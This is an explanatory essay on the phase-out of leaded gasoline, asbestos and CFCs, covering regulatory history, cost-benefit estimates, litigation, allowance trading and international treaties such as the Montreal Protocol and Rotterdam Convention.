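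Even then, EPA postponed the limits until October 1979. It also set looser limits for small refineries, which made up about 60 percent of the total and often lacked equipment for raising octane. Large refiners had to average 0.8 grams of lead a gallon in the first year and 0.5 after that, while the smallest could use 2.65. Some of these small refineries existed only because federal oil price controls had favoured them since the 1970s embargo. The number of American refineries rose from 268 in 1973 to 324 in 1981.

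The limits applied to the average lead content of leaded and unleaded gasoline combined, so a refinery could comply just by selling more unleaded. The rules and the replacement of older cars had together cut gasoline lead by about 80 percent by the early 1980s.

In August 1981 the Reagan White House announced a review of the lead rules that was widely expected to relax them, but the rules were tightened instead. Loeb's *Leading the Charge* attributes this to opposition from the public and from many of the larger refiners, which had fought lead regulation since the 1920s. These refiners had since paid for equipment to make unleaded fuel, and weaker rules would have helped competitors that had not. Past investment usually leads companies to defend a harmful technology, but these refiners had invested in the alternative and so defended the restriction.

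EPA's October 1982 rules limited leaded gasoline to 1.10 grams of lead per gallon, ended most special treatment for small refineries within a year, and let refiners trade lead allowances. A refinery that made 5 million gallons with 0.90 grams in each used a million grams less than its allowance, and could sell the difference to a refinery that was over the limit. About 73 percent of refiners were trading by the second quarter of 1984. From 1985, refiners could also bank unused allowances for later. If a refinery banked a million grams, it could use them to make 10 million gallons at 0.20 grams per gallon in 1986, when the limit was 0.10.

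Trading gave small refineries more time to comply without increasing the total amount of lead. Newell and Rogers estimate that the system saved hundreds of millions of dollars compared with similar rules without trading or banking, but add that its flexibility probably led to more violations and made enforcement harder.

Drivers were a bigger obstacle to phasing out lead than refineries were. In a 1983 EPA survey, about 15.5 percent of vehicles that needed unleaded fuel were running on leaded, which was cheaper and had higher octane. This misfuelling ruined catalytic converters and kept up demand for lead. EPA expected that without new rules, leaded fuel would never fall below a fifth of the market, even as old cars were retired.

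In March 1985 EPA announced that it would cut the limit on lead in gasoline to 0.50 grams per gallon that July and to 0.10 the following January. Wilson (1985), in *EPA's Lead Phasedown Action*, called this the agency's greatest single step towards eliminating lead in gasoline as a public health hazard. EPA did not ban lead entirely because it thought older engines with soft valve seats might need a trace of it.

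This step is why people often say that leaded gasoline left the American market in 1986. Leaded fuel contained very little lead by then, but EPA still expected legal users to want nearly 29 billion gallons of it that year. Congress's ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles took effect on 1 January 1996, when leaded fuel made up 0.6 percent of gasoline sales. Measured to the ban rather than to 1986, the withdrawal lag after Clark's letter of October 1922 was about 73 years.

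### What leaving lead cost

The case for the 1985 rule relied on evidence that did not exist in 1973. A national health survey tested Americans' blood between 1976 and 1980, as unleaded fuel was becoming more common. According to a summary in the Cry Wolf Project's *Phase Out of Leaded Gasoline Evidence*, Annest and colleagues (1983) found that blood lead fell 37 percent in those years while the lead in gasoline fell by half.

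Lead in gasoline and lead in blood fell together, and other evidence supported a causal link. Blood lead rose every summer, when people drove more, and fell again afterwards. Researchers had also altered the isotopes in gasoline lead to trace it in people's blood. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985) concluded that gasoline supplied about half the lead in American blood during the 1970s. On that estimate, halving the lead from gasoline would lower blood lead by only about 25 percent, so other sources were probably declining too.

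Schwartz and colleagues worked for EPA, and theirs was the official analysis of the rule. To estimate its cost, they used a computer model of the refining industry, which found the cheapest way to make the fuel the country needed. They ran it with a limit of 1.10 grams and again with 0.10, and took the difference in cost. Running the model twice meant that if it was too optimistic about refineries in general, most of the error would cancel out. These are their results for 1986:

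| Item | Millions of 1983 dollars | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Children's health | 600 | Medical care and extra teaching |
| Adult blood pressure | 5,897 | Mainly deaths avoided among white men aged 40 to 59 |
| Other exhaust pollutants | 222 | Fewer converters ruined by leaded fuel |
| Vehicle maintenance | 914 | Exhausts, spark plugs and oil that last longer |
| Fuel economy | 187 | More energy in each gallon, and cleaner sensors |
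| **Total benefit** | **7,821** | |
| **Refining cost** | **608** | |

The largest benefit, from lower blood pressure, is also the least certain. The studies linking lead to blood pressure were so new that EPA did not rely on them, and the total depends heavily on valuing each death avoided at $1 million. Without the blood pressure benefit, the remaining benefits are still about three times the cost. The figure for children is probably too low. It includes about $3,500 for each of 172,000 children whom the rule would keep below the official level of concern, but nothing for lasting brain damage or for children who were already below that level.

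Lead and the chemicals that refiners added with it corroded exhausts and spark plugs, and the extra maintenance cost the country more than the lead saved at the refinery. Removing most of the lead would have paid for itself even if it had been harmless to breathe.

Fuel prices at the pump gave drivers a reason to choose leaded gasoline. Unleaded cost less than two cents more per gallon to make, but about seven cents more to buy. Someone driving 10,000 miles a year at 15 miles per gallon would save about $47 on fuel by using leaded and spend about $17 more on maintenance.

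The refining cost comes to about 0.6 cents a gallon when spread over the roughly 100 billion gallons that Americans were expected to burn in 1986, or about 1.6 cents when spread over only the gallons that would otherwise have been leaded. A study commissioned by the Lead Industries Association put the cost for 1988 at $995 million, about twice EPA's estimate. Schwartz and colleagues could reproduce that figure by adopting the study's assumptions, some of which they thought unreasonable. But even the industry's figure was lower than the benefits for 1988, which came to about $1.66 billion excluding those related to blood pressure.

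By 1985, then, the United States barely depended on lead. Its dependence in an earlier year such as 1965 is harder to judge. The model left out the cost of existing equipment, since that money was already spent, and refineries had plenty of spare capacity. Their reformers, the units that provide much of the increase in octane, were running at half capacity and would need to reach only about two-thirds. Refiners had therefore probably paid part of the cost of giving up lead already, while preparing for unleaded cars.

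In the same analysis, an extra octane number cost about 0.7 cents a gallon when refiners had to build new equipment as well as run it. At that rate, replacing ten octane numbers would have cost roughly seven cents a gallon, the same as the price gap that drivers of newer cars were already paying. The cost would have been higher if every refinery had needed the equipment at once, and large projects took two to three years to plan and build. A sudden ban in 1965 could well have caused shortages and left many cars knocking. That risk was a good reason to give several years' notice of a ban, but it hardly explains a delay that began in the 1920s, when there was almost nothing to replace.

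Unleaded fuel also did less damage to valves than feared. Laboratory tests had shown that it could wear out soft valve seats at sustained high speed under heavy load. But in the mid-1970s the US Army switched many kinds of vehicle to unleaded, including heavy trucks, as well as generators, and detected no increase in valve trouble. By 1976 the armed services had moved to unleaded wherever they could get it. So the engines' need for lead, which kept a trace of it in gasoline after 1986, was at least partly imaginary, and the evidence for this was already about ten years old.

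In *Environmental Policy Since Earth Day I*, Freeman weighs the benefits of 1970s environmental laws against their costs. He counts the removal of lead from gasoline among the clear successes and the control of other vehicle pollution among the failures. But the programme to control other vehicle pollution brought in catalytic converters, which need unleaded fuel. The average blood lead of young American children fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996.

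### Withdrawal abroad and the uses that remained

American companies had spread the additive around the world, and by the mid-1970s Europe was putting about as much lead into the air as the United States, some 200,000 tonnes a year. Europe had long had other options, such as Discol, an alcohol blend that British stations sold from the 1930s to the 1960s. Needleman and Gee say Europe's coordinated phase-out ran from 1998 to 2005, beginning with the Aarhus Protocol, a 1998 treaty on heavy metals. The European Union banned leaded gasoline in 2000, some 25 years after the first American cars with converters.

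Some countries kept using leaded gasoline long after substitutes were available. The World Bank recommended a worldwide phase-out in 1996, reporting that alternatives were on the market, that engineers understood them well, and that the savings in health care were worth more than ten times the cost of switching. In 2001, 25 countries in sub-Saharan Africa agreed in Dakar to remove lead from their fuel. Iraq and Jordan were still using leaded gasoline in 2005, and a few countries continued after 2012. Poorer countries may have found it harder to pay for new refinery equipment, but they could copy methods that others had tested.

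The American ban of 1996 exempted fuel for aircraft, racing cars, farm equipment and boats. Piston-engine aircraft are the hardest of these to change (jets burn kerosene, which needs no lead). Their high-compression engines need high-octane fuel to prevent knock, as similar car engines do, but knock in flight can kill the people on board. Owners tend to keep small planes for decades, so new models replace old ones slowly. These planes also have no catalytic converters, so their makers never had GM's reason for wanting lead removed.

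## Asbestos: a material that stays in buildings and in company liabilities

Asbestos stays in a building long after it is installed, whereas leaded gasoline is burned within days of being sold. Pipe insulation fitted in 1960 can still shed fibres when a plumber cuts into it today. Manufacturers can remain legally liable to the people they harmed for almost as long, and for decades this gave them a reason not to admit the danger.

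### What asbestos did well

Asbestos is the commercial name for six minerals that split into fine, strong fibres. The fibres do not burn, and they resist most solvents. Factories can spin them into cloth or mix them into cement to strengthen it, as straw strengthens mud brick. Manufacturers put them into boiler insulation, fireproof gloves, roofing sheets, floor tiles and brake linings. Water companies bought asbestos-cement pipe mainly because it was strong and did not corrode.

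Asbestos was also cheap, and still is. *A Peek behind Russia's Asbestos Curtain* (2026), by the anti-asbestos campaign group IBAS, reports that importing countries paid between $480 and $500 a tonne for Russian fibre from 2022 to 2025, or about 50 cents a kilogram.

Three of the six asbestos minerals dominated the trade: chrysotile (white asbestos), crocidolite (blue) and amosite (brown). Chrysotile producers have long argued that their mineral is less dangerous than the other two. That is probably true for mesothelioma, but all three cause cancer.

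### How the fibres cause disease

The thinnest asbestos fibres float in the air and reach the deepest parts of the lungs. Immune cells normally swallow dust and carry it away, but they cannot swallow a fibre longer than themselves, and their failed attempts inflame the surrounding tissue. In asbestosis, which usually follows heavy exposure, years of inflammation scar and stiffen the lungs until the patient struggles to breathe. Inflammation and DNA damage can also lead to lung cancer, and the risk is much higher for smokers. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen, sometimes follows quite light exposure.

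Cancers caused by asbestos usually appear twenty to fifty years after a person first breathes the dust. By then many workers have retired or changed trades, and a doctor who sees a smoker with lung cancer has little reason to ask about a job in the 1940s.

Growth in use hid the harm further. Suppose a country's asbestos use doubles every ten years and deaths follow exposure by thirty years. This year's deaths come from exposure thirty years ago, when use was an eighth of its present level. Anyone who compares this year's deaths with this year's use will underestimate the danger by a factor of eight. If the country stops using asbestos today, annual deaths will still rise eightfold over the next thirty years.

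### How the evidence grew

In 1898, Lucy Deane, one of the first women to inspect factories for the British government, reported that asbestos dust had injured workers' lungs and that its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope. She had doctors' opinions on individual cases but no figures for how common the injuries were.

In 1930, Edward Merewether, a medical inspector, reported that 95 of the 363 asbestos textile workers he had examined had scarred lungs, and that the proportion rose steeply with years in the job. He examined only people who were still at work, so he missed those who had died or left through illness. His colleague Charles Price, an engineer, worked out how to control the dust. The government introduced regulations for asbestos factories the following year, but they did little for the men who fitted asbestos in ships and buildings.

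In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll published a study of 113 men who had worked for at least twenty years in the dusty parts of one English asbestos factory. Eleven had died of lung cancer, compared with fewer than one expected from national death rates. All eleven also had asbestosis, and the risk seemed lower for men who had spent less time there before the regulations. A manufacturer could therefore argue that the cancers came from past exposure and that ventilation had since solved the problem.

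That argument was harder to make after 1960, when the pathologist Christopher Wagner and two colleagues described 33 cases of mesothelioma in South Africa. All but one of the patients had probably been exposed to blue asbestos, most of them in the mining district of the north-western Cape. Some had never worked with asbestos but had lived near the mines, often as children. Wagner had no comparison group, but mesothelioma was so rare that chance could hardly explain so many cases in one area.

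Irving Selikoff, a New York physician, then studied the people who installed asbestos products. He and his colleagues used the membership rolls of two insulation workers' unions to trace 632 men who had entered the trade before 1943. By the end of 1962, 45 of them had died of cancer of the lung or its lining, compared with the six or seven that national rates predicted. With the rolls, he could count men who had died or left the trade, and he did not need the manufacturers' permission to use these records.

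These studies, the last of which appeared in 1964, also showed that better ventilation would not be enough. It could protect weavers in a few dozen factories, but nobody could put extractor fans on every building site or use them to protect a child who lived beside a mine. American consumption still grew for nine more years, peaking at 803,000 tons in 1973, according to *Asbestos*, the US Geological Survey's annual summary of the trade (Flanagan, 2026).

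### Mining towns and hard-to-replace uses

Asbestos mines often support whole towns, and one in Quebec was called Asbestos until its residents renamed it in 2020. Brazil's only asbestos producer kept mining after the country banned the material in November 2017. A court injunction allowed this until February 2019, according to the U.S. Geological Survey's *Asbestos* (2022). That July, the state of Goiás, where the mine is, passed a law in the producer's favour, and mining for export resumed.

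Brazil's Supreme Court upheld its ruling against asbestos in February 2023. In August 2024 the state of Goiás gave the mine five years to close, but the five years start only when the company and the state agree on a closure plan. They had not agreed by the end of September 2025, and Flanagan estimates that Brazil mined 150,000 tons in 2025. The delay protects local income, since Brazil no longer permits anyone to use asbestos.

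Most users of asbestos could switch to another material more easily than the miners could find other jobs. Glass fibre, cellulose, steel fibre and several plastics can each replace it in some uses. Replacement was difficult mostly in equipment that engineers had designed around asbestos, such as the brakes of older cars and the cells in which some factories make chlorine.

### Why admitting the danger was expensive

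A company that has sold a harmful product for years risks lawsuits over past harm if it admits the danger, a cost that the owner of the dirty power plant did not face. Suppose a manufacturer has already exposed 20,000 workers and exposes another 500 each year. A warning label would protect the new workers, but the 20,000 could also learn from it why some of them are ill, and their lawyers could use it as evidence that the company knew of the danger. If one in ten of the 20,000 then won $50,000, the company would owe $100 million.

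Keeping quiet adds about $2.5 million a year to the company's eventual damages, but it may delay payment until the present managers have retired. The damages are still to come, unlike a sunk cost, and the company may escape some of them if the victims never learn what made them ill.

American manufacturers had seen this risk by the 1930s. Johns-Manville, the largest of them, settled with eleven workers in 1933 on condition that their lawyer bring no more cases. Two years later Sumner Simpson, the president of another manufacturer, wrote to Johns-Manville's lawyer that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Fear of losing customers could explain the letter just as well as fear of lawsuits could. Workers also had little chance of winning a lawsuit in those years, because compensation laws generally barred them from suing their employers.

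That changed in 1973 with the case of Clarence Borel, a Texas insulation worker with asbestosis and mesothelioma. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that manufacturers had to know what experts knew about their products and warn the people who used them. Gelman (2026), a lawyer who represents injured workers, writes in the commentary *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* that the case "opened the modern era of asbestos litigation". Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of the claims it expected.

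After 1973, liability discouraged the use of asbestos. A builder who chose it risked being sued, and an insurer had reason to object. Flanagan attributes the replacement of asbestos in its traditional American markets to health and liability concerns. So the threat of lawsuits probably prolonged the silence before 1973, though nobody can say by how many years, and then did a lot to end American use.

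### The American ban that failed

EPA began work on an asbestos ban in 1979, under the Toxic Substances Control Act. An expert panel reviewed more than a hundred studies, and the agency concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. Its 1989 rule would have ended almost all uses in three stages by 1997. EPA assigned products to stages based on how dangerous they were and how soon substitutes would be ready. It expected the rule to save 202 lives, or 148 if it gave less weight to lives saved later, and to cost $450 million to $800 million.

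In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, which had also decided Borel's case, overturned the rule. Judge Jerry Smith accepted that asbestos was toxic. But the law required EPA to use the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection, and the agency had compared only a ban and no new rules at all. It had not estimated how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace controls would save. EPA saw little point in doing so because it believed no exposure was safe, but Smith replied that Congress had not asked it to reduce the risk to zero.

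The court also objected to what some of the bans would cost. These are EPA's own estimates for four products:

| Product | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost (millions of dollars) | Cost per life saved (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cement pipe | 3 | 128–227 | 43–76 |
| Shingles | 0.32 | 23–34 | 72–106 |
| Coatings | 3.33 | 46–181 | 14–54 |
| Paper products | 0.60 | 4–5 | 7–8 |

The rule as a whole cost somewhere between $2 million and $5.5 million per life saved. Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths that EPA hoped to prevent, and banning them was comparatively cheap. EPA had thus combined a ban that was fairly good value for money with several that were very poor value. In its analysis of leaded gasoline a few years earlier, EPA had valued each death avoided at $1 million.

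The delay between exposure and disease made the benefits look smaller too. EPA counted only lives saved up to 2000 and described any saved later as unquantified benefits. Smith pointed out that a twenty-year-old starting work at the time would still be at risk more than thirty years after the calculation ended. The true benefits were therefore larger than EPA's figures, but he would not let the agency use uncounted lives to justify a cost of $43 million or more per counted life.

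He also wanted EPA to discount future lives as economists discount future money, counting from the date of the illness rather than the date of exposure. This makes it harder to justify banning substances that take longer to kill, because at 3 percent a year, preventing a death thirty years from now counts only about 41 percent as much as preventing one today.

Smith's other main objection was that EPA had declined to compare the risks of asbestos with those of its likely substitutes, many of which could also cause cancer. Plastic pipe, for example, contains vinyl chloride, and in a separate proceeding EPA had estimated that emissions from the plants making the plastic might kill up to twenty people a year. Banning asbestos pipe would save three or four people in thirteen years. EPA had some plausible reasons to think the substitutes were safer, but it had not tested them.

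The problem with banning asbestos brakes was the cars already on the road. Nearly all new cars had asbestos-free disc brakes, and Smith thought a ban for new cars looked reasonable. But older cars had brakes designed around the insulating properties of asbestos, and a study that EPA had commissioned warned that replacement linings without it might not be safe. The ban might therefore have caused more deaths from road accidents than it prevented from cancer. EPA had left replacement brakes to the last stage because of these difficulties, but it had not estimated how many accidents might result.

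The court therefore found that replacement brakes really did depend on asbestos for technical reasons, but it objected to the pipe ban mostly because of price and the risks of plastic. It did not find that the country needed asbestos in general. The court sent the whole rule back to EPA and later had to clarify what remained of the first stage, in an order that Environmental Law Reporter (1992) reprinted. The ban survived for new uses and for a few products that companies had already stopped making, so it applied only where nobody still depended on asbestos.

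EPA never produced a replacement rule under the old law. According to Rothschild (2024), the agency did not try again for decades to ban any chemical already on the market under that law, while officials, campaigners and members of Congress argued over whether the law or the agency was to blame. Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016. By then American consumption of asbestos fibre had fallen by more than 99 percent from its peak, almost entirely without a ban.

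### The chlorine makers and the 2024 rule

Chlorine production was the only American industry still using raw asbestos fibre. The plants pass an electric current through salt water, which produces chlorine at one end of a cell and sodium hydroxide at the other. The two react if they meet, so a porous sheet of asbestos keeps them apart. Flanagan (2020), in *Asbestos*, reported that 11 American plants used these sheets and together made about a third of the country's chlorine.

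Other plants already used synthetic membranes instead of asbestos. But a plant cannot simply switch to membranes, because they need different cells and purer salt water. The companies depended on the equipment around the asbestos, while the fibre itself was a trivial expense. In 2021 the whole industry used about 310 tons, at an average import price of $1,880 a ton, for a total of less than $600,000.

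EPA's rule of March 2024 stopped imports of chrysotile fibre that May but let chlorine makers use what they had in stock. Most of their plants must stop using asbestos by 2029, but companies with several plants can convert them one after another, finishing by 2036. The last permitted import, sheet gaskets for plants that dispose of nuclear material, ends in 2037. Consumption had already fallen to about 50 tons by 2025.

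The rule drew lawsuits from both sides. Chemical industry associations said it went too far. The United Steelworkers union objected that, during the transition, EPA protected workers who handle asbestos gaskets in titanium dioxide plants but not in other chemical plants. Public health groups wanted the rule to cover more types and uses of asbestos.

In mid-2025 EPA said it would reconsider the rule, and the Fifth Circuit paused the lawsuits but not the ban. Less than a month later, EPA dropped that plan and decided to consider issuing guidance instead. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025) reported that rewriting the rule could have taken two and a half years.

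The industry's resistance was also weakening. In May 2026 the associations dropped one of their three claims. Bloomberg Law's *Chemical Industry Coalition Drops One Claim in Asbestos Lawsuit* (2026) reports that they did so because the companies concerned already met the requirement. The chlorine maker Olin withdrew its own challenge the same month.

On 19 November 2026, in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, the Fifth Circuit dismissed the remaining challenges to EPA's asbestos ban because none of the challengers had shown in time that the rule injured them or their members (Engelhardt, 2026). The ban therefore stands, but the court did not decide whether it was lawful. Two months earlier, another panel of the same court had struck down EPA's similar rule on methylene chloride, a solvent. National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* suggests that the methylene chloride decision could disrupt EPA's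 use of the Toxic Substances Control Act as much as the 1991 asbestos ruling did.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain banned blue and brown asbestos in the mid-1980s and white asbestos in November 1999. A European Union directive that same year required all member states to ban white asbestos by 2005, and several had already done so.

France was one of them. Canada, then a major exporter of asbestos, complained to the World Trade Organization that France could have allowed asbestos under strict controls instead of banning it. In 2001 the WTO's appeal judges sided with France. They accepted that it was entitled to aim at stopping the spread of asbestos disease altogether, and that controlled use would not achieve that. EPA had lost on the same issue in 1991, largely because American law set a different goal. It required EPA to show that milder measures could not reduce the risk to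 an acceptable level, which did not have to be zero.

The European bans also cost fairly little because they came late, after most users had already moved to other materials. Europe exempted some existing chlorine plants, as the United States did, and let them keep their asbestos sheets until 2025.

### Production today and the Rotterdam Convention

Four countries mine nearly all the world's asbestos. Flanagan estimates that in 2025 Russia produced 310,000 tons, China and Kazakhstan 250,000 each, and Brazil 150,000. World consumption was about 930,000 tons, less than half the 2 million tons consumed in 2000. Most of it goes into cement pipes, roofing sheets and other building materials in Asia, so the amount of asbestos in place there is still growing. The figures are uncertain, particularly for Russia, where newer data showed that output was normal after it had seemed low.

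The Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, has not slowed the asbestos trade. When a chemical is listed under the treaty, exporters must tell the importing country about its dangers and respect that country's decision on whether to accept shipments, but the chemical is not banned. The member countries agreed in 2006 that chrysotile asbestos meets the criteria for listing, but listing requires consensus, and a few countries have blocked it ever since.

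Insurance Journal (2011) reported that Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam were among the countries that objected in 2011 to listing chrysotile asbestos under the Rotterdam Convention. Canada's last asbestos mines stopped production that year. Its government announced in 2012 that it would no longer oppose the listing, and banned asbestos in 2018. The medical evidence had not changed much in the meantime, so the loss of the industry more likely explains Canada's change in policy.

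Six countries still objected to listing chrysotile in May 2025. IISD's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) also describes a 2023 proposal to get around such vetoes by creating a separate list for blocked chemicals, which narrowly missed the three-quarters majority it needed. At the 2025 meeting, Kazakhstan proposed and then withdrew a rule allowing members to drop an item left unresolved after three meetings. Chrysotile is due for discussion again in Panama City in April 2027.

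### What a ban leaves in place

A ban on new use stops the stock of asbestos from growing but does not remove the asbestos already in buildings. If a country demolishes or clears 2 percent of its remaining asbestos-containing buildings each year, half will still contain it after 34 years. Someone who breathes dust in one of those buildings might not fall ill for another thirty or forty years. Old refrigerators also still hold CFCs after sales end, but few refrigerators last as long as a school building.

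Asbestos in good condition, sealed behind paint or inside a wall, releases few fibres, whereas careless removal can spread them through a building. It is therefore often safer to leave the material alone, record where it is and check it regularly. That works only while the records survive and everyone who drills into a wall consults them. It also leaves the cost of removal to a later owner.

A 1986 law requires American schools to inspect for asbestos and plan how to manage it. Schools may seal or enclose the asbestos instead of removing it. According to a court opinion published by Justia, the law covers more than 30,000 schools in very different circumstances, and the American Cancer Society had told Congress that there was no known safe level of exposure.

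The 2024 ban does not cover asbestos already in buildings either. Firefighters are exposed to it when old buildings burn, and one of the unions challenging the rule cited government figures showing that firefighters develop mesothelioma at twice the general rate. According to Gelman, the court found the union's claim of increased risk too speculative to count as an injury.

Asbestos also remains in British buildings more than 25 years after the country's last ban on it. In 2022 the House of Commons Work and Pensions Committee cited an estimate that about 300,000 non-domestic buildings still contained asbestos. The committee recommended a 40-year deadline for removing it, but the government declined to set one.

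## CFCs: dependence on installed equipment and a faster withdrawal

The main uses of CFCs ended far sooner after the first credible warning than those of leaded gasoline or asbestos. Two chemists published the warning about CFCs in June 1974. Industrial countries stopped making CFCs for nearly all uses at the end of 1995, a withdrawal lag of about 21 and a half years. Developing countries had until the end of 2009, 35 and a half years after the warning. The lag also varied widely by use. American companies took CFCs out of most spray cans within five years of the warning, while a few asthma inhalers contained them until 2013.

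### What CFCs did well

A refrigerator cools food by evaporating a liquid in pipes inside the cabinet, which absorbs heat. A compressor then helps turn the vapour back into a liquid outside the cabinet, which releases the heat. Early refrigerators used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and a leak of any of them could poison a household. Switching to CFC-12 removed that danger, and manufacturers later used it in car air conditioners too.

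CFC-11 boils at about room temperature, so it was useful for making plastic foam. It evaporated as the plastic set and left bubbles of a gas that conducts heat poorly, which made the foam a good insulator. Electronics factories used CFC-113 to wash grease and solder residue off circuit boards without damaging the plastic parts. But in the early 1970s more than half of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 went into spray cans, where they only had to push out deodorant or hair spray.

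### How chlorine destroys ozone

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, studied what eventually happens to CFCs in the air. Measurements showed that the atmosphere held roughly as much of the two main CFCs as industry had ever made, so hardly any had broken down. The chemists found no process near the ground that removes them. CFCs barely dissolve in water, so rain does not wash them out, and they do not react with the molecules that clean most other pollutants from the air.

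Sunlight near the ground does not break them up either. Oxygen and ozone high in the atmosphere absorb ultraviolet light with wavelengths below about 290 nanometres, as Rowland (2006) illustrates, and CFCs absorb only light of shorter wavelengths than that. Over some years, however, the gases drift up to 20 to 40 kilometres, where enough of this light remains to knock a chlorine atom off a CFC molecule. Two reactions follow:

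Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, the chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, forming chlorine monoxide and leaving ordinary oxygen. In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom that could otherwise have formed new ozone. This produces more ordinary oxygen and frees the chlorine atom to react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules this way. The cycle pauses when chlorine reacts with methane to form hydrogen chloride, though other reactions can free the chlorine again. It ends only when the chlorine sinks to the lower atmosphere and rain removes it.

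Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere, which in 1974 held about five years' worth of production. If emissions stayed constant, a gas that lasts 50 years on average would build up to 50 years' worth, or ten times the 1974 amount. If it lasts 150 years, it would reach thirty times the 1974 amount. But emissions weren't constant, as American production of such chemicals had grown by 8.7 percent a year in the 1960s.

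Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone, so the warning was a prediction. But it was based on laboratory measurements of reaction rates, which made it much stronger than Clark's 1922 conjecture about lead dust. Molina and Rowland also pointed out that the damage would keep growing for some time after emissions fell, because gas already released would still be rising into the stratosphere. They admitted that their calculation covered only reactions between gases, because almost nothing was known about reactions on the surfaces of particles.

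### The Antarctic measurements

In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their Halley station in Antarctica had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. The best models at the time predicted that CFCs would destroy a few percent of the world's ozone over many decades.

Satellites showed that the thinning covered the whole continent. Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units, and 100 units equal a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground level. According to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum*, nobody had seen a value below 220 before 1979. The lowest value was 194 in 1979, 154 in 1983, 124 in 1985 and 73 in 1994.

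The Antarctic ozone hole forms because of chemical reactions on cloud particles. During the dark winter, strong winds circle the pole and keep warmer air out, so the stratosphere gets cold enough for thin clouds to form. Hydrogen chloride and another chlorine compound, both fairly harmless to ozone, react on the cloud particles to produce chlorine gas. When the sun returns in spring, it splits the gas into chlorine atoms, which destroy most of the ozone at some altitudes within weeks. Measurements from aircraft flying from Chile in August and September 1987 showed ozone falling where chlorine monoxide was high, which convinced most of the remaining doubters.

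### Why spray cans were easy

People use up a spray can within months, so there was no lasting equipment to replace. Manufacturers could use butane or propane as the propellant, which cost less than CFCs, or sell the product as a roll-on, stick or pump. Butane and propane burn, so the factories that filled the cans needed better fire protection, at modest expense.

American shoppers began avoiding spray cans soon after the 1974 warning, and S. C. Johnson, a large maker of household sprays, gave up CFCs in 1975. In December 1978, federal rules banned companies from filling most kinds of spray can with CFCs. Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans. The European Community asked only for a 30 percent cut in the use of CFCs in spray cans, although European companies could buy the same butane propellant. Britain and France had large CFC producers and opposed stricter limits, so politics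 explains Europe's delay over spray cans better than dependence on CFCs does.

Other uses needed changes to equipment or working methods:

| Use | Main replacements | What else had to change | End of main American use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most spray cans | Butane, propane, pumps and roll-ons | Filling lines | 1978 |
| New car air conditioners | HFC-134a | Oils, hoses and compressors | 1994 models |
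| Insulating foam | HCFCs, later HFCs and hydrocarbons | Foam recipes and fire protection | 1995 |
| Washing circuit boards | Water, other solvents, or no washing | Soldering methods and purchasing rules | 1995 |
| Asthma inhalers | HFCs and dry powder | Drug formulas, trials and approvals | 2013 |

HFC-134a, the main replacement for CFC-12 in car air conditioners, does not mix with the mineral oil that lubricated the old compressors. Engineers had to develop new oils and test them with every seal and hose, while toxicologists spent years checking that HFC-134a was safe. Refrigerators insulated with a worse foam would have used more electricity or needed thicker walls.

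Circuit boards turned out to be easier to clean without CFCs than their makers had thought. American military specifications called for CFC cleaning, and many civilian factories followed them, so a supplier that changed its method alone risked losing contracts. When industry and the military tested alternatives together, they found that many boards could be cleaned with water or didn't need cleaning at all. The Canadian company Northern Telecom reported spending about $1 million to stop using CFC solvents and saving about $4 million. Part of the dependence on CFCs therefore came from an untested belief that they were necessary, like the belief that most old engines needed lead.

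These other uses grew between 1978 and 1986, and by the mid-1980s they had brought world production back to about its 1974 level. By then, millions of people had bought refrigerators and air conditioners that ran on CFCs, which were already suspected of damaging the ozone layer.

### How the Montreal Protocol dealt with dependence

In March 1985, two months before the Halley paper appeared, governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research and cooperation but not to any cuts. The Montreal Protocol, adopted on 16 September 1987, required members to freeze their use of CFCs at the 1986 level from 1989, then cut it to 80 percent of that level from 1993 and to half from 1998. In London in 1990 they agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 industrial countries moved their deadline to the start of 1996.

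The treaty defines a country's use as production plus imports minus exports, and the original limits applied to five CFCs together, weighted by how much ozone each destroys. Each country could therefore start with the uses that cost least to replace. Suppose a country uses 100 tonnes of CFCs, with 35 in spray cans, 15 in solvents and 50 in refrigeration and foam. It can meet the 50 percent target by ending the first two uses and leave refrigeration and foam for later. Much of Europe was in roughly this position. The United States had already made its least expensive cuts in 1978, so it had to start on the harder uses sooner.

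The successive steps also gave owners time to wear out their equipment. According to an industry estimate, American equipment worth $135 billion depended on CFCs in the 1980s. After a ban on making the gas, owners could keep servicing this equipment with recycled or stockpiled CFCs until they would have replaced it anyway. The treaty's engineering panels, whose members came largely from companies that used CFCs, reported regularly on which uses had a workable substitute. The treaty's member countries could then bring deadlines forward for chemicals already on the list without ratifying a new treaty. The US government divided the national limit into allowances that companies could trade, as refiners had done with lead.

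Poorer countries used few CFCs in 1987 but expected to buy many more refrigerators. The treaty gave them about ten more years to comply. China and India thought this was not enough and joined only after the London meeting created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching. For example, the Fund can pay for new foam-making machines that a factory needs to comply with the treaty, so the country does not have to give up growth to protect the ozone layer.

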